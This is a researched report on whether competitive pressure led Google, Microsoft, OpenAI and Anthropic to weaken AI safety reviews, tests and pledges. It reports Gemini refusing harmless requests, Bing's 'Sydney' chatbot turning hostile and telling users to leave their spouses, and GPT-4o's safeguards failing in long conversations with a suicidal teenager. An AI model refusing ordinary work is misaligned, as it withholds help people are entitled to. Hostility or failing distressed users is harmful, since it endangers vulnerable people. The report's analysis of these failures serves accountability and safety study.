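Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg in a statement that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees agreed that Google had done enough checks and thought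 Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Both sides agree that reviewers advised against the launch and that the final document did not include that advice as a recommendation. They disagree about whether reviewers were entitled to give it. Gennai's explanation depends on the word "experiment", and employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had chosen that label hoping the public would forgive the products' faults. If experiments need no verdict from reviewers, calling Bard an experiment removed a step from its review. The label also came with real precautions, including fewer users, but using it still meets the definition of cutting a safety corner, because Google redefined a step and could then launch sooner.

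Meta, like Google, was under pressure to change its reviews. Its employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), so some of the demand for speed came from staff rather than from frightened executives.

### The image generator and the search summaries

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and enabled it to make pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Google switched the feature off. Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo quoted by Big Technology, and Fortune (2024) reported that Brin conceded Google had "definitely messed up".

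Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in a blog post quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because an image generator may otherwise draw, for example, nearly every doctor as a white man. It had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as one for soldiers of a particular 1940s army. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

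The fault therefore came from a fairness measure that Google had tested too little. This does not fit well with the main claim of the anonymous former employee in the same Fox Business article, who said that after ChatGPT the company decided "We don't care about fairness anymore". The former employee also said that colleagues who wanted to examine Bard's data before its launch were told there was no time because Google was "losing to ChatGPT". Google responded that these claims were old, came from a single former employee and inaccurately described how it launches products.

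Much of what the former employee described would have weakened reviews even without competition from ChatGPT. Google promoted people for launching products. Staff submitted products for review through an online form that had no deadlines or alerts, and some reviewers had no technical background. Nobody could force the team that built a product to work with the team that tested for fairness. The evidence that competition caused the hurried launch of the image generator is much weaker than the evidence about Bard, partly because the former employee's most specific claims concern Bard.

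In 2023 Pichai was still wary of putting generated answers into search. In an interview quoted by Fortune, he said that if a parent looks up the dose of Tylenol for a child, "there's no room to get that wrong". In 2024 Google put AI summaries at the top of many search results, and one of them suggested eating rocks. Google then reportedly reduced the number of summaries. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) attributed that year's stumbles at Google and Microsoft to flaws that were already known. The higher standard Google had set for search in January 2023 did not prevent an obviously bad answer a year and a half later.

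Google seems to have become more careful after that without slowing down. Big Technology found in late 2025 that the company was working faster than before and making fewer embarrassing mistakes, which insiders credited to Pichai's memo and changes to the company's structure. The mistakes of 2024 were evidently not a necessary result of working fast.

### Microsoft, Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI began with worry about falling behind. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried", according to Confino (2024). Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and had committed $11 billion by March 2023.

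In the summer of 2022, Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model and asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu. The result impressed him, and he pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI. Ethicists and other employees had already warned in writing that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot, because the chatbot sometimes gave false answers.

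That October Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people at its largest, to about seven. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles. In a recording obtained by Platformer and quoted in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, John Montgomery, a vice president, explained the decision to the team. He said that pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he replied that "the pressures remain the same". Most of the team moved to other parts of Microsoft, and the company laid off the rest in March 2023.

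Few documents about AI companies connect haste to a loss of safety staff so directly. The connection is slightly weaker because Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time of the final layoffs, and it said its total spending on responsible AI was rising, with hundreds of people still doing such work. But a company can spend more on safety and still lose the people who check a particular product. Employees said the team had proposed stopping users of Microsoft's image generator from requesting pictures in the style of living artists, and that Microsoft launched the tool without this restriction. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

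Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited number of people in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, became hostile or told users to leave their spouses. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns. The limit took only days to introduce and ended conversations before they became long enough to go wrong.

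Microsoft might have limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot sooner. On November 23, 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies, but they resembled what other users saw in February 2023. Microsoft may have missed a single forum complaint, but its president said that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the chatbot's potential harms together before the launch, Semafor reported. Either their tests did not include enough long conversations or the company knew of the problem and launched anyway.

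The most quoted message about speed came after the launch and so cannot explain it, but it states the reasoning for moving fast unusually clearly. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that stopping to worry about problems the company could fix afterwards would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", and that the difference can be a matter of weeks. This reasoning applies well enough to errors that can be fixed later, such as a false answer about eggs, but badly to mistakes that cannot be undone.

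### The test in India

The complaint from India also matters because Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful new models before their first release. Microsoft later wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which the new Bing used.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account, carried by NZ Herald. He had heard that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour but did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

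Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but other people have since supported it. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that an employee had taken aside Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released the model without completing a required safety review, according to the passage, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the matter was "just kind of completely ignored". Microsoft has also withdrawn its denial and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

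That confirmation covers which model Microsoft used, but the evidence that Microsoft lacked approval still comes from people at OpenAI, who had some reason to blame their partner. Hilton's criticism, however, seems to apply to OpenAI as well. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could also be true, if the review took place between the test in India and the February launch. Microsoft probably did skip a required step, one more formal than any Google is known to have skipped with Bard.

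Microsoft also did so before ChatGPT was released. The Indian user's complaint came a week before the release, and Montgomery described the pressure from Scott and Nadella more than a month before it. The shock that led to Google's code red therefore was not what made Microsoft hurry in 2022.

### Why the challenger hurried too

Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Five points would bring in $10 billion a year, nearly as much as it had invested in OpenAI. Mistakes in search would also hurt Microsoft less than Google, because far fewer people relied on Bing.

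Google was the incumbent in search and Microsoft the challenger, so Google had much more to lose by damaging its search engine. This explains where each company took its risks. Google planned to hold search to a higher standard than its other AI products and launched Bard separately. Microsoft put its chatbot straight into its search engine, over the objections of some of its own ethicists.

Microsoft began to hurry earlier than Google, and the step it reportedly skipped was more formal, even though it had less existing business to lose. A large enough prize therefore seems sufficient to make a company careless, as it is in the mathematical models of AI races. Microsoft also continued to emphasize speed after the emergency had passed. In 2025 Jay Parikh, who leads much of its AI engineering, said the work was "all about speed" and described the goal as improving products faster than Google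 and other rivals, according to Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025).

Microsoft also had fears of its own. Scott's 2019 email was about falling behind, and a competitor with better AI could have threatened the company's large office software and cloud computing businesses. Although Microsoft was a challenger in search, it was an incumbent in almost all its other markets. The comparison with Google therefore shows that a company can rush out a search chatbot even when its search business isn't threatened, but it doesn't show how Microsoft would have acted with nothing to lose.

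The two companies also sped each other up. Microsoft gained from being first only because Google would follow, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. This resembles the race in Choi and colleagues' model, where each company releases early because it expects the other to.

Microsoft could still delay a product in response to strong criticism. In June 2024 it postponed the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature, because of concerns about privacy and security.

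### The four links at each company

| Link | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders saw a threat | Yes. They declared a code red within weeks of ChatGPT's release | Partly. They worried about rivals' AI from 2019 but had little to lose in search |
| The company moved faster | Yes, according to its internal plans and its staff | Yes, but from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT |
| It weakened a safety step | Yes for Bard's review; probably for the image generator's testing | Probably, in the Indian test and in the cuts to its ethics team |
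| The threat was the reason | Largely, for Bard; unclear for the image generator | Doubtful. The chance to win search customers explains more |

For Bard, the timing supports the fourth link well. Google refused to release Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021 and 2022, then changed its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's success and released Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, the following March. Alphabet's shares fell too late to have caused the code red, so investors' anger can explain only the last few weeks of haste. Layoffs began in January, after Google had proposed the Green Lane and the lower fairness score.

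Two other explanations remain. The first is that LaMDA had improved enough by 2023 to deserve to pass a review that it deserved to fail in 2020. Google said it had made the program safer and more accurate over the years, but its own reviewers did not think it was ready. The second is that ChatGPT changed what the public would tolerate. Smith (2026) reported in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* that Fox, a senior Google executive, was surprised that people embraced a chatbot that was slow and often wrong. If so, Google had less reason to fear that a launch would hurt its reputation, just as waiting became more dangerous for its revenue.

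Greater public tolerance probably accounts for some of the change, and it is hard to separate from fear because both began with the same event. But tolerance would make a launch acceptable without making it urgent, so it does not explain why Google needed a fast track or why Walker told safety executives to get in line.

Google did not suffer the loss its leaders feared. Its search revenue rose by 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion. By May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google may have overestimated the threat, or the code red may have averted it. Fox does not think Google should have launched sooner and less carefully, and told Smith that accuracy had served the company well.

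### Embarrassment and danger

Most of the known damage was to the companies. The telescope error cost Alphabet's shareholders a lot of money but could not have injured anyone. The pictures of Nazis were offensive and historically false, and Google quickly removed the feature. Sydney's outbursts were unpleasant, and a lonely or unstable user might have taken them seriously. Gennai's team had listed harm to emotionally attached users among its concerns about chatbots, and Microsoft's ethicists worried that people would believe Bing was human.

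Bard's advice on diving and flying was dangerous, though neither Bloomberg nor the Times described anyone harmed by following it. Few people would land a plane on a chatbot's instructions, but many more ask chatbots about medicines. Microsoft reported in March 2023 that Bing had 100 million daily users, so a fault that hurt one user in a million would hurt 100 people every day. This is a good argument for the limited launches that both companies chose, because they could find such faults while they still had few users.

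A limited launch gives less protection against a model that a few people could use to do great harm. This is one reason to check what a new model can do before anyone outside the company has it, and that check was part of the Deployment Safety Board's job. GPT-4 was rude to some Indian users, and no one has reported greater harm there. But if Microsoft skipped the review, it began the test before it had the board's judgment on the risk of great harm.

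## OpenAI under threat: the GPT-4o launch, DeepSeek and the code red over Gemini 3

ChatGPT's success turned OpenAI from a challenger into an incumbent, with the most popular chatbot and users that Google, Anthropic and others wanted to win over. OpenAI was accused three times between May 2024 and December 2025 of hurrying because of a competitor. The evidence varies considerably between the three cases.

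### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new preparedness protocol, a set of tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had squeezed these evaluations into a single week. Three anonymous people said that some of the safety team felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated the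 protocol as an afterthought.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. To prepare for the short schedule, the team had rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

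The fallback plan was a safeguard because it let OpenAI keep its launch date even if the new version failed. But it could only help if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem and someone had time to understand the results. OpenAI rushed both the tests and the review, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its analysis.

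An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future. The preparedness team member said the team had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." The last two remarks suggest that OpenAI gave the tests less time than its own staff thought was needed, which counts as cutting a corner even if the tests missed nothing.

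The article names no competitor as the reason for the launch date. That claim comes from a lawsuit.

### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their original complaint alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

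The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

If all of this is true, GPT-4o meets all four conditions for saying that a threat made a company cut a corner. But a complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove, and these claims have very different support:

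| Claim | Who makes it | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testers did the catastrophic-risk evaluations in one week | The Post's sources | OpenAI's preparedness team member agreed |
| One week was enough | The preparedness team member | His word, against complaints from other employees |
| OpenAI had planned months of testing | The Raine family | The complaint cites "reports", but the Post's article does not say how long OpenAI had planned to test |
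| Altman moved the date to beat Google | The Raine family | The complaint gives no source |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | The Raine family | The Post reported complaints from staff, but not that Altman rejected them |

The one-day gap suggests that OpenAI chose the date with Google in mind. But a company can pick a particular day to take attention away from a competitor without giving up much testing. The testers lost one week if OpenAI would otherwise have launched on May 20, and about six months if it would have launched in November. OpenAI's internal schedules from early 2024 would show when it had planned to launch.

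The complaint also alleges two other motives, neither of which requires a close competitor. It accuses unnamed investors of pressing OpenAI to release the model faster "to meet financial and/or competitive objectives", and it says OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent.

Some of the complaint's supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The complaint says the rushed launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers, beginning with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the next day. But according to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he was probably describing earlier products.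 His account suggests that OpenAI was already rushing its work, which makes it harder to blame the GPT-4o rush on one Google event.

### Whether more testing would have helped

The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Another month of those tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal teenager.

The family's argument about a different set of tests is stronger. According to the complaint, the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, suggests that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in that format, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. Testers choose cases likely to reveal failures, so the lower score doesn't show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use. But Adam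 Raine's conversations were long, and OpenAI wrote on the day his parents sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. That and the family's allegation could both be true, since a model can pass every short test and still fail in a long conversation. OpenAI had reason to test long conversations, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, had become hostile in them more than a year earlier. It is much less clear that a later launch date would have led OpenAI to do so, because a team can spend the extra time repeating short tests.

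The complaint also objects to a change in ChatGPT's rules. Earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the model was to listen to users in distress, suggest that they look for help and stay in the conversation.

The family calls this the removal of a safeguard. OpenAI could reply that the old rule covered harmful content rather than every mention of suicide, and that a flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. In its complaint, the family says that OpenAI made the change to keep users talking, and that the hurried schedule left the new rules contradictory. Only the second explanation would make the change a result of racing.

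### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats without enough context. It does not discuss why OpenAI launched GPT-4o when it did. In court the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Asianet Newsable reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that OpenAI had ignored the evidence of a rushed launch. OpenAI's silence on this point is not an admission, because a defendant that expects to win on other grounds has little reason to explain its schedule early in a case.

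In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI in California's courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raine case is in the same proceeding. Another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were still arguing their cases in San Francisco, so the claim that Altman moved the launch to beat Google remains an allegation.

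### DeepSeek's cheap model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests. Anyone could download it for free, and DeepSeek's own service charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for the same amount of output. Within about a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

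R1 was closer to disruption in Christensen's strict sense than anything Google had released, because it was much cheaper and nearly as good. OpenAI reacted quickly, contrary to his theory. A week after R1's release, Altman posted that it was impressive and that "we will pull up some releases".

Chief executives rarely announce that a competitor has made their company speed up. Altman admitted to hurrying but not to being afraid, and he wrote that a new competitor was "invigorating". He did not say which releases he meant. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but it seems to have arrived on its original schedule. On January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had said that external safety testing had taken place and that the model would be out in a couple of weeks.

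A better candidate is deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it on February 2 for subscribers paying $200 a month and published its system card on February 25, as it extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions. OpenAI therefore delayed a safety step, publishing its test results, until more than three weeks after launch. Limiting the first launch to a small group reduced the risk, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek caused the delay.

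OpenAI also revised its Model Spec on February 12. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take extra care with them. The complaint attributes the change to OpenAI's wish for more engagement, though the timing might suggest a response to DeepSeek.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that they had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of o3, a much more capable model, had less than a week.

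One o3 tester called the approach reckless and said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The Financial Times described pressure to keep a competitive edge, but the tester attributed the rush to demand, which can hurry even a company with no close competitor.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Days after the article, OpenAI published a revised safety framework that relied more on automated tests and contained a competitor clause.

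Automation can save a lot of time. A computer can put 10,000 dangerous questions to a model overnight, and another model can grade the answers, while a team of experts might need weeks. Automation helps much less with inventing new attacks. Some of the people who had only days were outside testers, and automating OpenAI's own tests does not speed up their work. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible for part of the reduction but probably not for all of it.

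A record of every test for each model since GPT-4, with the hours that people and machines spent on each one, would be the most direct way to choose between the two accounts. If automation explains the change, routine tests should have become shorter while experts kept roughly the same time for open-ended attacks. If OpenAI was rushing, experts should have lost time too.

The hours alone would not show whether the tests still worked, so it would also help to know when testers found each serious problem. If they were still finding new problems on the last day, they probably stopped too early. Suppose a team finds a tenth of the remaining problems every week. It would find 10 percent in one week and about 94 percent in 26 weeks. An automated process would have to do half a year of that team's work in one week to match the 26-week result.

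OpenAI could check its account by running its current tests on the version of GPT-4 that testers received in 2022, to see whether they find in a few days the capabilities that people took two months to find. If they did, that would support the account, though not conclusively, because people who already knew the dangers may have designed the new tests to catch them.

Knowing when testing times changed would help show whether automation or fear of competitors was the cause. Automation should shorten testing and keep it short, whatever competitors do. If fear were the cause, testing time should fall after a competitor's success and recover when the pressure eases. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, but the public evidence does not fit a sudden reaction to it very well, since OpenAI had already squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week eight months before R1 appeared.

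OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not one of the most capable, or "frontier", models. CyberScoop reported that a researcher at the security company SplxAI saw less difference than OpenAI did between the testing needed for frontier models and for fine-tuned ones. OpenAI's marketing repeatedly compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, which had a card. The exemption may be reasonable for a model that adds little new ability, but it lets the company decide which of its products need a published safety report.

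### The code red over Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into its search engine on the first day. Altman warned OpenAI's staff that Google's revival would bring "rough vibes", and on December 1 he declared a code red. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes Altman's memo, which called it "a critical time for ChatGPT".

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI expected it to bring in nearly $10 billion that year. Gemini had 650 million monthly users and was growing. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion, so if it lost its lead, it could have lost investors as well as customers. This makes it hard to separate OpenAI's fear of Google from its fear of disappointing investors.

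Altman postponed several projects so that more people and computing power could go to ChatGPT. Goldman lists the company's advertising plans among them, and other reports add AI agents for shopping and health and a personal assistant called Pulse. In its own code red three years earlier, Google had planned more than 20 new products. OpenAI instead narrowed its focus to its best-known product, which is closer to what the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts. Postponing products can help safety, because reviewers have fewer to check.

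### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

In his memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.2, on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December and moved it up because of competition. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees asked for more time to improve the model, but executives refused.

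Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that some customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

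That is good evidence that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, but the company could still have moved the launch forward by two weeks. The timeline should also start with Gemini 3, which Google released about two weeks before the code red. If "several weeks" means three, customers received GPT-5.2 around November 20, just after Gemini 3 came out.

Simo's remark about "this week in particular" contradicts The Verge's report of an earlier date. She was in a position to know, but she also had a reason to avoid saying that Google had forced OpenAI to hurry. The Verge relied on unnamed people who may have seen only one of several provisional schedules. OpenAI probably did hurry, since Altman had announced the release in the same memo in which he declared the emergency, but it may have moved the release forward by only a couple of weeks.

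There is much less evidence that OpenAI weakened a safety step. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which doesn't mean they thought it was dangerous. A model that writes clumsy code may lose customers to Claude without endangering anyone. Quality and safety objections can overlap, for example when a model gives wrong medical advice, but the reports don't say that these employees raised such a problem.

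OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.2 on launch day, as an update to the GPT-5 system card, and described the model's safety measures as largely the same as those for previous models. The update contains no sign that OpenAI skipped a step, but a system card is weak evidence on this question because companies use it to report the tests they ran, not the ones they had planned, and need not disclose how many days the testers had.

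Simo said that GPT-5.2 was better on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. The several weeks of customer trials add little to this assurance, because the customers, including the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, were helping OpenAI test how well the model performed.

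Of the three cases, the code red shows most clearly that OpenAI felt threatened, but it offers the least evidence that the company cut safety corners. Altman declared an emergency because of a competitor and moved staff and computing power within days. The known harm was to advertising and other new products, and perhaps to the quality of GPT-5.2.

### Evidence of motive from 2026

The 2026 lawsuits state the motive more plainly than the earlier ones. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from June, alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o out while "fearing OpenAI was falling behind". The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from the same month, words its allegation almost identically but mentions competition, not fear.

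Both complaints support it with the employee's remark about the launch party, which the Post had published in 2024. Repeating one anonymous remark in dozens of lawsuits does not make it stronger evidence. The same caution applies to the lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical.

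Sworn testimony could be more useful, and some emerged that spring at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who now owns a competing AI company, argued that OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit business. In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The Lines complaint repeats this. The testimony bears on how far to trust Altman's explanations, but it does not show why he chose a launch date.

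At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to an expert on nonprofit boards, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that Molo's claims were true, so his answer does not confirm them. If the claims are true, OpenAI skipped a safety review six months before it compressed the tests for GPT-4o, but the reason it did so would still be unknown.

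The jury ruled in OpenAI's favour on May 18, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had sued over OpenAI's change into a business, so the verdict does not settle whether the company rushed its models.

The most credible new statement about competitive pressure is "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. He had little to gain by admitting to that pressure, apart from the regulation that the signatories wanted. But the statement describes the whole industry and doesn't mention any particular launch or test.

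The best evidence on GPT-4o would be OpenAI's launch schedules and messages from the weeks before it settled on May 13. The California plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand these over. They could also question Murati, who discussed the tight schedule with the preparedness team in April 2024 and so probably knows whether OpenAI had a later date in mind and, if so, why it gave that date up.

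## Voluntary safety promises under competition: Anthropic's 2026 revision and the wider record

Rushed safety tests leave little public record, so the evidence about OpenAI's launches comes largely from anonymous staff and lawsuits. Written promises are easier to track because anyone can compare versions. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop building stronger AI if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026, citing its competitors' likely behaviour as one reason.

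### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company committed to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level.

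Anthropic could keep this promise only if it noticed the danger in time. It planned to test a model every three months, and also each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning when a model had about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the warning point could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have only two-thirds of the dangerous amount. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If not, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

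Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

Anthropic presented the pause as central to its policy. Its statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that March, still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

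By then the company had loosened some of the details. In October 2024 it widened the emergency exception to cover ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It also listed the rules it had failed to follow in the policy's first year, according to the update log in Anthropic (2026). For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic then doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work.

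In May 2025, when Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users tricking the model. The explanation was sensible, but the change also made the policy easier to satisfy at about the time Anthropic had to satisfy it, which is one way a company can cut corners.

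### Why Anthropic removed it

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, the company has a stronger model. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and prioritized economic growth and competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop hackers from the most capable states is "currently not possible".

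Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition as a reason for the revision, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Of the reasons in the announcement, only the ambiguity of the tests has nothing to do with rivals, since a monopolist would find the results just as hard to interpret. The impossible level of security and the slow pace of legislation matter mainly because competitors would continue developing AI in the meantime. A monopolist could wait until the necessary security became possible, and slow legislation would matter less because there would be no competitors for the law to restrain.

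Anthropic makes that argument in the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for a threat, much as the airlines did when they cut fares before Southwest had flown a route. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, declared their emergencies after a rival had released a product.

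The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers. That may be true, but every developer can believe the same of itself, and a company that does will rarely conclude that it should stop.

### Pressure to find models safe

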